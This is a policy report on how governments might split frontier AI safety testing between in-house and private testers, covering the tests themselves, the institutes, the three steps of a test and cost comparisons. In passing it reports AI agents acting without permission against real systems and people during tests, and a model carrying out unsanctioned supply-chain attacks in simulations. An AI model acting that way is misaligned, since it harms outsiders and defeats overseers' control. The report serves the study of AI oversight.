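# Dividing frontier AI safety testing between government testers and private testers

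## What the tests are and who can carry them out

Frontier AI safety testing examines the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Governments in Britain, the European Union and the United States all want such tests, preferably before a model's release. They can use their own staff, buy tests from outside organisations, or supervise testers whom the AI developers pay. An official has to decide who does which test. Almost all the evidence on how to make that choice comes from other fields, such as financial auditing, public procurement and naval ship repair, and it applies only partly to AI.

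A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as Mythos, which the American company Anthropic launched in April 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier models as those performing no more than a year behind the state of the art. Some freely downloadable models meet that definition. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. Anyone can test a downloadable model without asking its developer, but a government needs the developer's consent or a legal power to test an unreleased one.

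An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. In a simple evaluation, a program asks the model a set of chemistry questions and scores the answers against a marking scheme. Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a model or its safeguards fail. For example, a biologist might spend a week trying to get a model to answer questions it should refuse.

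These methods differ considerably in labour and time. In its first year, the British institute described its practice in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Automated question sets are quick and cover many subjects, but they do not resemble real use, and the institute warned against drawing strong conclusions from them alone. Agent evaluations give the model software tools and a multi-step task, often to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Expert red-teaming goes deeper but takes more effort, so testers usually try each scenario only once. Human uplift studies, which compare people using the model with people using only existing tools such as a search engine, are the slowest.

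The institute arranged its tests in tiers, and a worrying result in one tier triggered the next. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A standard round with some manual work takes one to two weeks, and a full round with expert red-teaming takes several weeks. The institute called this its ideal end state, so these times should probably be read as targets.

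Agent tests have since become risky to run. In July 2026 the institute and two developers published accounts of AI agents acting without permission against real systems and people during capability tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. A tester who can write good questions may still lack the secure facilities that agent tests now require.

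### The three steps of a test

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides any audit or evaluation of an advanced AI system into three steps: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it.

In the chemistry example, development means choosing which harm to test for, writing the questions and marking scheme, and measuring how well human experts and novices do on the same questions. Without those human scores, nobody can interpret the model's score. Collection means getting access to the model, running the questions and getting the model's best possible performance, which specialists call elicitation. Testers may reword the instructions, add software tools or train the model further on similar tasks. This takes skill, and mistakes can go unnoticed because a capable model tested carelessly gets a low score, which makes it look safer than it is. Judging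 means deciding whether the result amounts to a danger, which requires a theory of how an attacker would use the model. The institute pointed out in *Early lessons* that such theories often rest on highly sensitive information about specific threats.

Different parties can carry out each step, as they do in other industries. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, most of them American. Public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps of certifying an aircraft as airworthy. For the security of radio-frequency devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. The comparison describes who does what but does not measure whether the arrangement works, so it is evidence that the steps can be separated but only weak evidence about where to separate them.

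One AI example is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) that the private company Scale built through a partnership with the US government's testing body and published in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it is meant to help government agencies determine the risk of AI models in chemistry. Although a private firm developed the benchmark, agencies can still collect and judge the evidence themselves.

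Splitting a test creates a problem at each handover, because someone who judges evidence that another party collected needs more than the final score. In the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight. A check of the booking may show success even though the record of the agent's steps shows a serious mistake along the way. A government that buys only the collection of evidence therefore needs the full record of each run and staff who can read it.

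### Four kinds of tester

In this report, in-house testers are government employees, although the AI industry usually uses "in-house" for a company's own people. The British institute argues that government testers can use national-security information in their evaluations in a way that others cannot, and that testers independent of the developer are free of its conflicts of interest.

Private testers hired by government are companies, non-profits or university groups outside both the government and the developer. The government sets the task, pays for the work and receives the results. The contract does not itself give testers access to the model, so unless a law or an agreement with the developer grants contractors access, they may be able to test only products already on sale.

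Developers may hire these same organisations as private testers. According to Brundage and colleagues, the developer usually grants access through a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. In the autumn of 2026 the White House and several leading developers released a voluntary Joint Commitment that extends this model. Under it each developer must engage an external auditor. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes approvingly that developers choose the auditor and that the auditor needs no government licence. A private body that does hold such a licence or designation is called an independent verification organization (IVO). Auditors under the Commitment assess the developer's internal controls, which is different from testing a model, so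 officials should not count these audits as model tests.

The fourth kind of tester is the developer's own testing staff. They get access to the model first and have the most obvious interest in a good result. Governments have to rely on their work, because nobody else can test a model during its training without the developer's permission.

Academics and campaign groups that neither side pays also test models. They mostly work with public products and information, which limits what they can learn about an unreleased system.

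### Three public bodies in late 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute was founded in November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece from September 2026, puts its annual budget at about £66 million. The piece also gives a figure of £240 million for government funding in 2025, which is consistent with that budget only if it covers several years. In October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

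The institute tests the most powerful models before release, by agreement with their developers. In a written answer in March 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan described the arrangement as collaboration with leading developers and said the tests had identified a large number of vulnerabilities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Some members of Parliament doubt that this is enough. In a Commons exchange in May 2026, Anneliese Dodds observed that pre-release analysis had not prevented the model Grok from producing over three million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach (Westminster Brief). Her example shows a limit of testing in general as much as of voluntary access, because even a tester with full legal powers has to look for the right harm, and someone has to act on the finding.

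The Burnham government is replacing the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with a broader business and science ministry. Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that any such reorganisation takes twelve months, which he equated with three generations of frontier models.

The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In 2026 the government renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Under its current mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that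 may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Developers frequently supply it with versions whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what a model can do separately from what it refuses to do. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* covers agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. The center has also renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*.

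So CAISSI has good access but poor resources. According to the Associated Press, it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and in November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Assuming a specialist costs $250,000 a year, which may be low for this labour market, $10 million would pay for forty people and leave nothing for computing. Stein and colleagues estimated, very roughly by their own account, that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees for auditing. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that the White House also planned to move three senior CAISSI officials into its own offices.

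Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opened a second American channel on 2 June 2026. The order calls for a classified process to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, the signals-intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A voluntary framework lets developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement. It gives the lead to the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, and only a consulting role to NIST's parent department. The United States thus also divides testing within government, between classified cyber benchmarks and CAISI's unclassified evaluations.

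Thirty days is short for this work. Under the British institute's targets, if a model raised concerns in the first two tiers, two to four weeks would pass before full expert red-teaming began, unless the testers ran the tiers at the same time.

Nobody outside the process can say exactly how the framework operates. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) calls it voluntary "in name only" and says the administration reportedly finished it in early August and declined to publish it. In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Such a restriction could matter greatly to the British institute, since it depends on developers' goodwill and most of the leading developers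 are American. The order has no provision on contractors, so its text does not settle whether an American official may pass a covered model to a private tester.

The EU is the exception because its rules are legally binding. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties for models that carry systemic risk, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models*, The Next Web, August 2026). Schwab and colleagues reviewed the rules of twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own and found no binding evaluation duty on model developers outside the EU. Almost every evaluation body in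 their sample lacked the power to act on its findings.

The Commission may still find its legal powers hard to use. Schwab and colleagues cite the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that repeated delays have weakened the Act and that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. The Commission has also recently negotiated for access. On 1 June 2026, two months before its new powers began, it confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, which had been out since April, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

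### Terms for costs and contracts

Marginal cost is the extra cost of one more test when the government already pays for the staff and equipment. Full cost adds a share of salaries, buildings and other fixed costs. Suppose a government chemistry team costs £1 million a year, runs twenty tests, and spends another £15,000 on computing for each. The marginal cost of another test is £15,000 if the team has time for it, and the full cost is about £65,000. A private bid of £40,000 would be above the marginal cost but below the full cost.

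A competitive tender is a published contest in which suppliers bid for a contract on price, quality or both. A direct award gives the contract to a chosen supplier without a contest. A framework agreement approves a group of suppliers in advance so that officials can order individual jobs from them quickly. Governments can also use marginal-cost allocation, which skips the contest and assigns each test to whichever tester, public or private, can do it at the lowest extra cost.

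### The official's decisions, in order

An official assigning a year's tests first decides which to keep in government. Some tests involve secrets that must stay inside government, and others maintain a skill that the state would struggle to rebuild, so these stay in-house whatever the price. For the remaining tests, the official compares the cost of doing each in-house with the cost of using a private tester, including supervision. The official then chooses whether to award the outside work by tender, by direct award or by an order under a framework agreement. Because model releases are irregular, the official must also settle how to keep scarce specialists available between them and who pays for their idle weeks. Finally, the agency checks the results. Its ability to do so depends heavily on the first decision, because an agency that has kept nobody able to run a chemistry evaluation will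 have trouble judging whether a report on one is sound.

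## Deciding which tests government should do itself

Three papers bear on which tests a government should run itself. Stein and colleagues derive a rule from other high-risk industries. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, adapt that rule to decide who should write each test. Brundage and colleagues would prefer private organisations to do most of the auditing under government supervision. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford co-wrote all three papers, although the third includes a caveat that not every author endorses everything in it.

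### Criticality, efficiency and the suitable tester

Stein and colleagues begin with criticality, which combines how much the risk could harm outsiders, how uncertain that risk is, how sensitive the information in the test is, and how much it costs to check the developer's claims. If criticality is high, they want a tester that the developer has not chosen, either a public body or a private tester that a public body appoints. They would let developers choose the tester only if experts understand the risk well and the test follows a standard procedure.

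Efficiency comes second, and it matters more as criticality falls. The official asks who already has the staff, skills and access, or who could acquire them at reasonable cost. The answer depends heavily on the number of tests. A public body can examine a handful of new aircraft designs, but not every new radio device. If there are many tests and none involves secrets, private testers can do them.

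In the last step, the official matches the test to a type of tester. Public bodies are independent of developers and can hold security clearances, but they grow slowly. Private testers appointed by government bring specialist skills, but appointing them takes time and some will lack clearances. Testers chosen by developers can expand fastest, but they have a reason to be lenient because they want repeat business. A developer's own testers know the product best but are the least independent. Stein and colleagues call these types idealised and add that a public body can also lose its independence, for example when its staff hope for jobs at the companies they test.

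Who should run an AI test depends heavily on how much access to the model it needs. In a black-box test, testers see only what goes into the model and what comes out. In a white-box test they can also examine its internal workings, and grey-box tests lie in between. Stein and colleagues want government directly involved in tests that concern critical risks such as threats to national security, need grey-box or white-box access, and expose sensitive information. They suggest a joint team of officials, appointed experts and senior people from the developer for these tests. They would leave black-box tests, such as standard question sets, and audits of a developer's governance and security to a private market under public oversight.

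Expert red-teaming does not fit neatly into this scheme, because a red team with only black-box access may still produce a detailed account of how to misuse the model. Officials should therefore consider what a test will reveal as well as what access the testers need.

### How much the nine regimes prove

The rule comes from nine auditing regimes, eight American and one the EU's regime for large online platforms. Stein and colleagues rated seven conditions in each regime as low, medium or high. They seldom had direct measures, so they used proxies. For example, they judged uncertainty by the length of an industry's international technical standards and the share still in draft, the cost of checking by how invasive the test procedure is, and sensitivity by the strictest secrecy classification that applies. They then ranked the regimes by how much of the developing, collecting and judging the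 public body does.

The table gives their ratings for the four conditions that make up criticality. In the average, low is 1, medium is 2 and high is 3.

| Regime | Possible harm | Uncertainty | Cost of checking | Sensitivity | Average | Rank by public involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant cybersecurity | High | Medium | Medium | High | 2.50 | 1 |
| Aircraft certification | Medium | Medium | High | High | 2.50 | 2 |
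| Medical software | High | Medium | High | Low | 2.25 | 3 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | 1.75 | 4 |
| Defence contractors' cybersecurity | Medium | Low | Low | High | 1.75 | 5 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | High | Low | Low | High | 2.00 | 6 |
| Radio-frequency devices | Low | Low | Medium | High | 1.75 | 7–9 |
| Company accounts | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | 1.50 | 7–9 |
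| Financial securities | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | 1.50 | 7–9 |
| Advanced AI | Low to high | Medium to high | Medium to high | Low to high | 1.50–3.00 | Not ranked |

Public bodies do the most in the three regimes with the highest averages, which supports the paper's main finding. The pattern is weak among regimes with lower averages. Online platforms and radio devices have the same average, but a public body takes part in every step for platforms, while private auditors do most of the work for radio devices. Stein and colleagues also found more public involvement in concentrated markets, where a few large firms dominate and a public body has fewer products to examine. Medical software is an exception, with many producers and heavy public involvement.

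Secrecy alone predicts very little about whether government does the testing itself. Radio devices rate high for sensitivity and medical software rates low, yet private testers handle the radio devices and government handles the medical software. Officials should be wary of keeping a test in-house merely because it involves some sensitive information.

The ratings are rough. To estimate the possible harm from medical software, the researchers used an entry in Britain's National Risk Register about accidents involving dangerous goods. They rated market concentration as high for defence contractors' cybersecurity, although they list an index value of 176 and set the threshold for "high" at 1,000. They call their cut-offs "somewhat arbitrary", and with only nine cases, a few changed ratings could reorder the middle of the table.

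The study does not measure whether any regime works. It assumes that a regime works when the auditor's characteristics fit the conditions, and it makes no causal claim. A regulator can have a formal role at every step and still leave much of the checking to the company. Aircraft certification ranks second for public involvement, yet Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as an example of excessive self-certification by a manufacturer.

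The cases also do not settle where AI belongs. Its possible scores range from the bottom of the table to well above nuclear power, because in 2024 the researchers could not say how severe the risks were or how secret the tests would become. They were more confident about market concentration. Assuming six developers, two with 25% of the market each and four with 12.5% each, the standard concentration index (the sum of the squared percentage shares) is 2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875, far above their threshold for a concentrated market.

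The sensitivity rating, which was uncertain, is now arguably high for cyber tests in the United States, because the executive order of June 2026 made the measurement of models' cyber capabilities a classified process. This alone raises the lowest possible score for these tests from 1.50 to 2.00, level with power grids. The score will be close to those of nuclear power and aviation, where public bodies do much of the work themselves, if an official also thinks the potential harm is severe, but not if they think it is modest. The nine cases cannot settle which view of the harm is right.

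### Who should write the test

Thurnherr and colleagues look only at the first step, developing the test, and describe four ways to do it. A government institute can write the test itself, which protects secrets and independence but uses a lot of its resources and does little for outside testers. It can write the test jointly with hired experts, which brings in rare skills but takes some coordination. A government or a developer can give grants to outside groups that work independently, which encourages experiments but gives officials less control over quality. Developers can also write tests themselves. They have the expertise and can do it cheaply, but they have an incentive to write tests that their own models pass.

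The abstract promises nine criteria for choosing among these, but the text lists eight. Four concern the risk:

- the subject expertise needed;
- the sensitivity of the information and any security clearances;
- how urgently anyone needs the test;
- whether the people writing it have a reason to want the risk prevented.

The other four concern the method:

- how much access to the model the writers need;
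- what the test costs to develop;
- the technical skill it takes;
- how easily an outsider can verify that the test works.

An official applies these in two rounds, first ruling out any candidate who lacks the skills, clearances, access or money, then comparing the rest on speed and independence. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, Thurnherr and colleagues recommend asking whether a public body would notice if the test did not work, and how long that would take. This is probably the most useful question in the paper, because a developer can safely write a test that officials can check in a day, but someone with no stake in the result should write a test whose flaws could go unnoticed for a year.

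Thurnherr and colleagues work through three cases. The first is a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, run by testers with almost complete access to the model. The potential harm is very large, the work may draw on classified information, and eliciting the model's best performance takes rare skill. They conclude that government should develop this test in-house, where its weapons experts can contribute without sharing secrets outside government. Stein and colleagues' rule leads to the same conclusion.

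Government also has a practical advantage over contractors here, because developers already give it what these tests require. According to NIST, the American center's agreements with developers support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across government may take part.

The second case also concerns biological weapons, but it uses a human uplift study to test whether a model helps people use information that is already public. The study is unlikely to contain anything classified, and designing it does not require deep access to the model. Few people know how to design such studies, and a model could help in many ways. Thurnherr and colleagues would therefore fund several outside groups and perhaps require developers to produce some tests that others can verify.

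The first two cases involve the same danger but lead to opposite answers, so the label "biological" is a poor guide to who should do the work. Thurnherr and colleagues say that officials should not overestimate the need for clearances, since much of the work on biological risk involves harmless questions, such as how well a model troubleshoots ordinary laboratory methods. They also assume that an uplift study would be fairly cheap to develop. Designing one may be cheap, but running it is slow and requires recruiting and supervising participants.

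Black-box cyber tests are the third case. Expertise exists inside and outside government, most of the information is unclassified, and test writers do not need deep access to a model. The recommendation is again to fund several outside groups and possibly to require verifiable tests from developers.

Events since January 2025 complicate this answer. The American government has chosen a classified process for its main cyber measurements, which limits what outside groups can contribute to them, though these groups can still write other cyber tests. The July 2026 incidents with AI agents matter more for the second step, because a group that writes excellent hacking tasks may have nowhere safe to run them. Even the AI Security Institute said in an October 2026 update that it still had work to do on the security of its own evaluations.

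Thurnherr and colleagues also point out that developing a test and using it can be hard to separate. Interpreting a score may require detailed knowledge of how the test was built, and some elicitation methods have to be adjusted for each new model. A government that buys a finished test therefore needs a record of how its developers built it and tried it out, and sometimes needs their help as well.

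### The case for private execution

Brundage and colleagues accept that public agencies do valuable testing, but they think a system that relies mainly on government will run into structural limits. Frontier models change quickly, and assessing them takes deep specialisation and sustained access to confidential details. Most governments have trouble hiring and keeping enough experts, and adjusting to new kinds of models as fast as private firms do. They also argue that because governments already regulate AI, enforce the rules and run national security policy, giving them the auditing as well would concentrate oversight in a single institution. If private bodies do the auditing, a failure or abuse in one institution is less likely to spread to the others.

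They conclude that auditing should be "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen". Government would accredit or supervise auditors, set minimum standards for their competence and independence, and punish negligent or misleading audits. This is roughly how financial auditing works. They reject a purely private system because they think it could turn into "compliance theater".

In *Send Them In*, Leicht makes a related case for placing outside evaluators inside the leading American developers. He argues that the federal government lacks the talent for this work, and that officials in a company's offices would be more intrusive than a third party. He adds that several parts of the government are competing to control AI policy, and if one of them builds a testing team and then loses the contest, the expertise may go to waste. Outside evaluators can work for whoever wins. The White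 House's plan to move three senior officials out of the Commerce Department's testing center suggests that this worry is reasonable.

These arguments apply less directly to model tests than they first appear to. Brundage and colleagues are mostly concerned with auditing whole companies, including their security and decision-making, and Leicht is concerned with investigating incidents and watching developers from inside. Someone could agree with both and still want government to test a new model for weapons risks. Many of the people who wrote the Brundage paper work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would gain work under the proposal. Officials should know about this interest, although it does not make the argument wrong.

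Brundage and colleagues give too little evidence for the claim about hiring and speed. Their section on government auditing has no figures on recruitment, turnover or delays, and elsewhere in the paper they credit the British and American institutes with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release. The British AI Security Institute said in October 2024 that it had built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams in under a year. It has continued to test new models, and in September 2026 it published an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations.

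The American center has managed with much less. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists proposal to replace it with a stronger body, calls the center's funding precarious and its evaluations consistently rigorous. The federation is arguing for more money, so it has some reason to praise the staff. Still, the record shows that a government team can test frontier models competently, though nobody has yet shown that one can test every important release for every serious risk.

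Private testing capacity is also limited. Leicht writes that METR comes closest to being able to do the whole job he describes, that Apollo Research is approaching that point, and that the others have narrower specialities. This weakens the argument about concentrated power too, because if only one or two private organisations can do the work, giving it to them spreads power less than the argument implies.

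### What government can do that private testers cannot

Supporters of direct government testing have three main replies. The first is that governments know things private testers do not. Even a developer's paper, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), lists classified intelligence, expertise in defending against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and secure computing among the assets that no private company can replicate.

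Government may hold this knowledge without its testers being able to use it. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary that shares its title with OpenAI's proposal, Khan (2026) argues that the necessary clearances, data-sharing arrangements and links between agencies do not yet exist in usable form, and suggests that arranging them may prove harder than gathering the intelligence did. The American center's agreements and its group of experts from several agencies are a start, but the center has not said how many of its evaluations used classified material. An official who wants to keep a test in-house because of secret knowledge should first check that the testers can obtain it.

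Classification also has a political drawback. *OpenAI offers a new policy blueprint* quotes Dean Ball, one of Brundage's co-authors, who prefers a civilian agency that tests mostly in unclassified ways because he thinks this would keep testing from turning into a licensing regime. His position shows that worry about concentrated power can be a reason to do more government testing in the open, as well as a reason to use private testers.

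The second reply concerns conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues themselves trace the Enron and Wirecard scandals to auditors' dependence on a few large clients. Frontier AI has very few potential clients, so a private tester that relies on developers' fees can hardly avoid the same dependence. If government chooses and pays the tester, much of this problem goes away, although the tester may still hope for other work from the developer later.

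The small number of developers is also an efficiency argument for government testing. Khan estimates that there are roughly five frontier developers and argues that government could assess them faster and more independently than a private testing industry, which would first have to be created. This fits Stein and colleagues' second step, in which private testers become necessary mainly when there is too much work for a public body. But the number of developers is a poor measure of the work, because each one releases several models a year, and each model may need separate tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

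The third reply, that government has to practise testing to judge other people's tests, seems the most important. Stein and colleagues advise government institutes to build their expertise by doing audits. Someone who has never tried to get better performance out of a model will struggle to tell whether a low score reflects a harmless model or careless testing. Advocates of private testing also need government to have this skill, since they rely on officials to supervise the auditors. Leicht concedes that his plan requires some capacity inside government, but maintains that overseeing evaluators is easier than overseeing the training of frontier models.

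This gives government a reason to keep some tests that it could safely buy. These tests form a core workload, meaning work that a public body keeps so that it does not lose an ability. The workload need not be large. If an agency buys ten cyber evaluations a year, its staff might run two and repeat part of another that a private tester has already done. No source gives the right number of AI tests to keep.

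OpenAI proposes dividing the work by occasion instead. The American center would test the most capable models before release, and private assessors certified by the center would examine developers periodically, with particular attention to AI that helps build its successors. The center could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Khan observes that the requirement would therefore bind developers only as far as the center had the staff and tools to keep up. OpenAI has an obvious interest in those terms. The division itself is workable, but it does not specify which parts of a pre-release test could go to a private tester.

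### A division by type of test and step

The table combines the two approaches. Here, Stein, Thurnherr and their colleagues are in the public camp with Khan, and Brundage and colleagues are in the private camp with Leicht.

| Type of test | Developing it | Collecting the evidence | Judging the result | Where the camps stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard question sets on unclassified subjects | Private testers | Private testers, with government repeating a sample | Private testers, under government review | They agree |
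| Human uplift studies using public information | Several private testers | Private testers, to a design that government approves | Government | They agree on private development and part on who judges |
| Black-box cyber tests using unclassified information | Private testers | Whoever has a secure enough facility, with some runs kept in government | Government | They agree on private development and part on how much government should run |
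| Black-box red-teaming for weapons risks | Government and hired specialists together | A joint team | Government | They part, because the access is shallow but the findings are sensitive |
| Weapons tests with deep access to the model | Government, with cleared specialists where needed | Government, with the same specialists | Government | They part most clearly: the private camp would give private auditors secure access |
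| Any test that uses classified threat information | Government | Government | Government | The public camp reserves these; the private camp's argument does not deal with them separately |

Some of these entries go beyond what either camp has written. Thurnherr and colleagues support private testers in the second and third rows, but they discuss only development, not who should judge the results. The table assigns that task to government because an official has to decide what to do about a danger to the public, and must understand the evidence well enough to defend the decision. The facility requirement for cyber tests follows from the July incidents, and could favour a private tester with the better facility.

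The table's assignments for weapons tests also depend on what government can do. An agency with no one who can run a white-box biology test has to hire a cleared specialist for a joint team, or ask an allied government's institute for help, while training someone to take over. In an emergency, speed may have to come first. Thurnherr and colleagues say that when harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, the quickest capable party should develop one.

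Many tests will fall into more than one row, and it is often better to split them than to assign them to a single one. Suppose an official wants to know whether an unreleased model would help someone make a chemical weapon. A private company could write several hundred unclassified chemistry questions and measure how well human experts answer them. Government chemists could add a smaller set based on intelligence about real attempts. The agency's testers would then run both sets on a version of the model without safeguards, perhaps with a hired specialist to help with elicitation, and officials would judge the combined result. The company would not need to see the classified questions or the unreleased model.

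## Comparing the cost of a government test with a private bid

After setting aside the tests that government must do itself, an official can decide most of the others by comparing a private tester's price with the cost of doing the same test in-house. The result often depends on whether that cost is the government team's marginal cost or its full cost, including salaries and buildings, since a private bid can fall between the two. The official can use marginal cost to place a single test this year, but needs the full cost to decide how large the team should be.

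### The rule for a single test

An official should use government staff when:

marginal cost + value of any test displaced < private price + monitoring cost

The value of a displaced test is what the government loses when its staff drop other work to make room. It is zero if they have time to spare. The rule leaves out salaries because the government will pay them either way. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses spending for the US Congress, makes a similar distinction in *Costs of Submarine Maintenance at Public and Private Shipyards* (2019). The CBO says that comparing only marginal costs may be appropriate for a one-off choice between a Navy yard and a private yard, but that a decision about long-term capacity should include every cost the government can adjust over time.

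Suppose a government team costs £2 million a year and can run 20 tests in that time, with each test adding £30,000 for computing and other expenses. The full cost of a test is then £130,000, including £100,000 of the team's fixed costs. A private tester bids £80,000 for one test, and the government would spend another £10,000 on monitoring, so the private route costs £90,000. The table applies the rule to five situations.

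| Situation | Cost of the government test | Cost of the private test | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team has spare time this year | £30,000 | £90,000 | Government |
| The team is full and would drop a test worth £150,000 | £150,000 | £90,000 | Private |
| The team is full and would drop a test worth £50,000 | £50,000 | £90,000 | Government |
| Next year, the government could save the team's whole £2 million | £130,000 | £90,000 | Private |
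| Next year, the government could save only £1.2 million of it | £90,000 | £90,000 | Equal |

If the government's testing team has spare time, buying the test for £90,000 will cost the government £60,000 more than having the team do it, because it pays the team's salaries either way. An official who compares the bid with the full £130,000 cost of a government test, which includes those salaries, will wrongly expect to save £40,000.

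The full cost per test also depends on how many tests the team runs. If it runs only ten a year, each test carries £200,000 of fixed costs and the full cost rises to £230,000. An agency that accepts every private bid below full cost can therefore leave its own team with fewer tests, raise the team's cost per test, and then outsource even more because the team looks expensive.

Something like this happened at American naval shipyards while they charged the Navy prices that covered all their costs. CBO's 2007 report *Comparing Working-Capital Funding and Mission Funding for Naval Shipyards* gives the example of the Norfolk yard, where the Navy said as many as 1,000 skilled workers were idle after ships left unexpectedly for Operation Desert Storm. The yard had to recover the losses through higher rates in later years.

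### When the team is full or can change size

Suppose the team already has 20 tests when a new model arrives. If it makes room by dropping a test worth £150,000 to the government, the government loses that value but saves the £30,000 the test would have cost, a net loss of £120,000. Adding £30,000 for the new test brings the total to £150,000, so the official should buy the new test from the private bidder. If the dropped test was worth only £50,000, the total is £50,000 and the team should run the new test itself. The two options cost the same when the dropped test is worth £90,000, the price of the private bid.

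Nobody can put an exact value on a safety test, so it may be easier to ask what the displaced test would cost to buy. One of the 20 tests might be a standard question set that a private tester would run for £45,000, including monitoring. The official could buy that test and assign the team to the new model, which would cost the government an extra £45,000 instead of the £90,000 needed to buy the new test. If the tests take similar amounts of staff time, a team at full capacity should keep the tests that are expensive to buy and outsource the cheaper ones.

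Staff can also work longer hours. CBO found that the shipyards mainly used overtime to match their workforce to their workload. The marginal cost of a test may therefore rise gradually as the team gets busier, well before it has to refuse work.

The calculation changes when the government sets next year's budget, because it can then hire, move or release staff. In the example, 20 government tests cost £2.6 million a year and 20 private tests cost £1.8 million. If price and quality held at that volume, using private testers would save the government £800,000 a year, and on cost alone it should wind down its own team.

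Few government teams could be closed without leaving some costs behind. Perhaps £800,000 of the £2 million pays for secure rooms and specialists that the government needs anyway for the tests it has reserved. Buying the 20 tests privately would then save only £1.2 million of fixed costs, or £60,000 a test. Adding the other £30,000 a test brings the saving to £90,000, the same as the private bid. An official should therefore ask the finance department which costs would end if the tests were bought privately, because an average that includes every cost will overstate the saving.

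The same reasoning applies to hiring more testers. Suppose one more tester would cost £150,000 a year and could run three tests in that time. Each test would cost £80,000, slightly less than buying it. If developers release fewer models than expected and the new tester runs only two tests, each would cost £105,000, which is more than buying it.

New staff also take time to become useful. Riposo, McMahon and colleagues concluded in *Current and Future Challenges to Resourcing U.S. Navy Public Shipyards* (2017) that the Navy could not build a fully productive workforce in time for its near-term peaks in workload, and suggested outsourcing some of the work. An AI testing agency is probably in a worse position, because it may have only weeks' notice of an important release.

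### What happened when Navy yards bid against private yards

From 1985 the US Navy let its own public shipyards bid against private ones for some overhauls and repairs. *Navy Maintenance* (1988), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that in the first three years the Navy put about $823 million of work on 31 vessels out to competition, and public yards won about 80% of it by value. GAO's *Navy Maintenance* (1994) found that public yards had won less than 14% of the surface-ship contracts since 1988.

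These figures exaggerate the change, because one measures value across all vessels and the other counts contracts for surface ships. About $568 million of the public yards' early winnings came from overhauls of five nuclear missile submarines that only one private yard was qualified to do. Without those five, the public share was about 35%. The public yards won four of the first 18 surface ship contracts, or 22%, and by September 1990 they had won five of 43, according to GAO's *Navy Maintenance* (1990).

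The Navy had meanwhile told public yards to include a proportionate share of all overheads in their bids. One public yard had earlier bid for a surface ship by counting only the extra costs of the job, reasoning that its other work already covered its fixed overheads, and it won the contract. GAO found that if the yard had included its share of overheads, its price would have been higher than the lowest private one.

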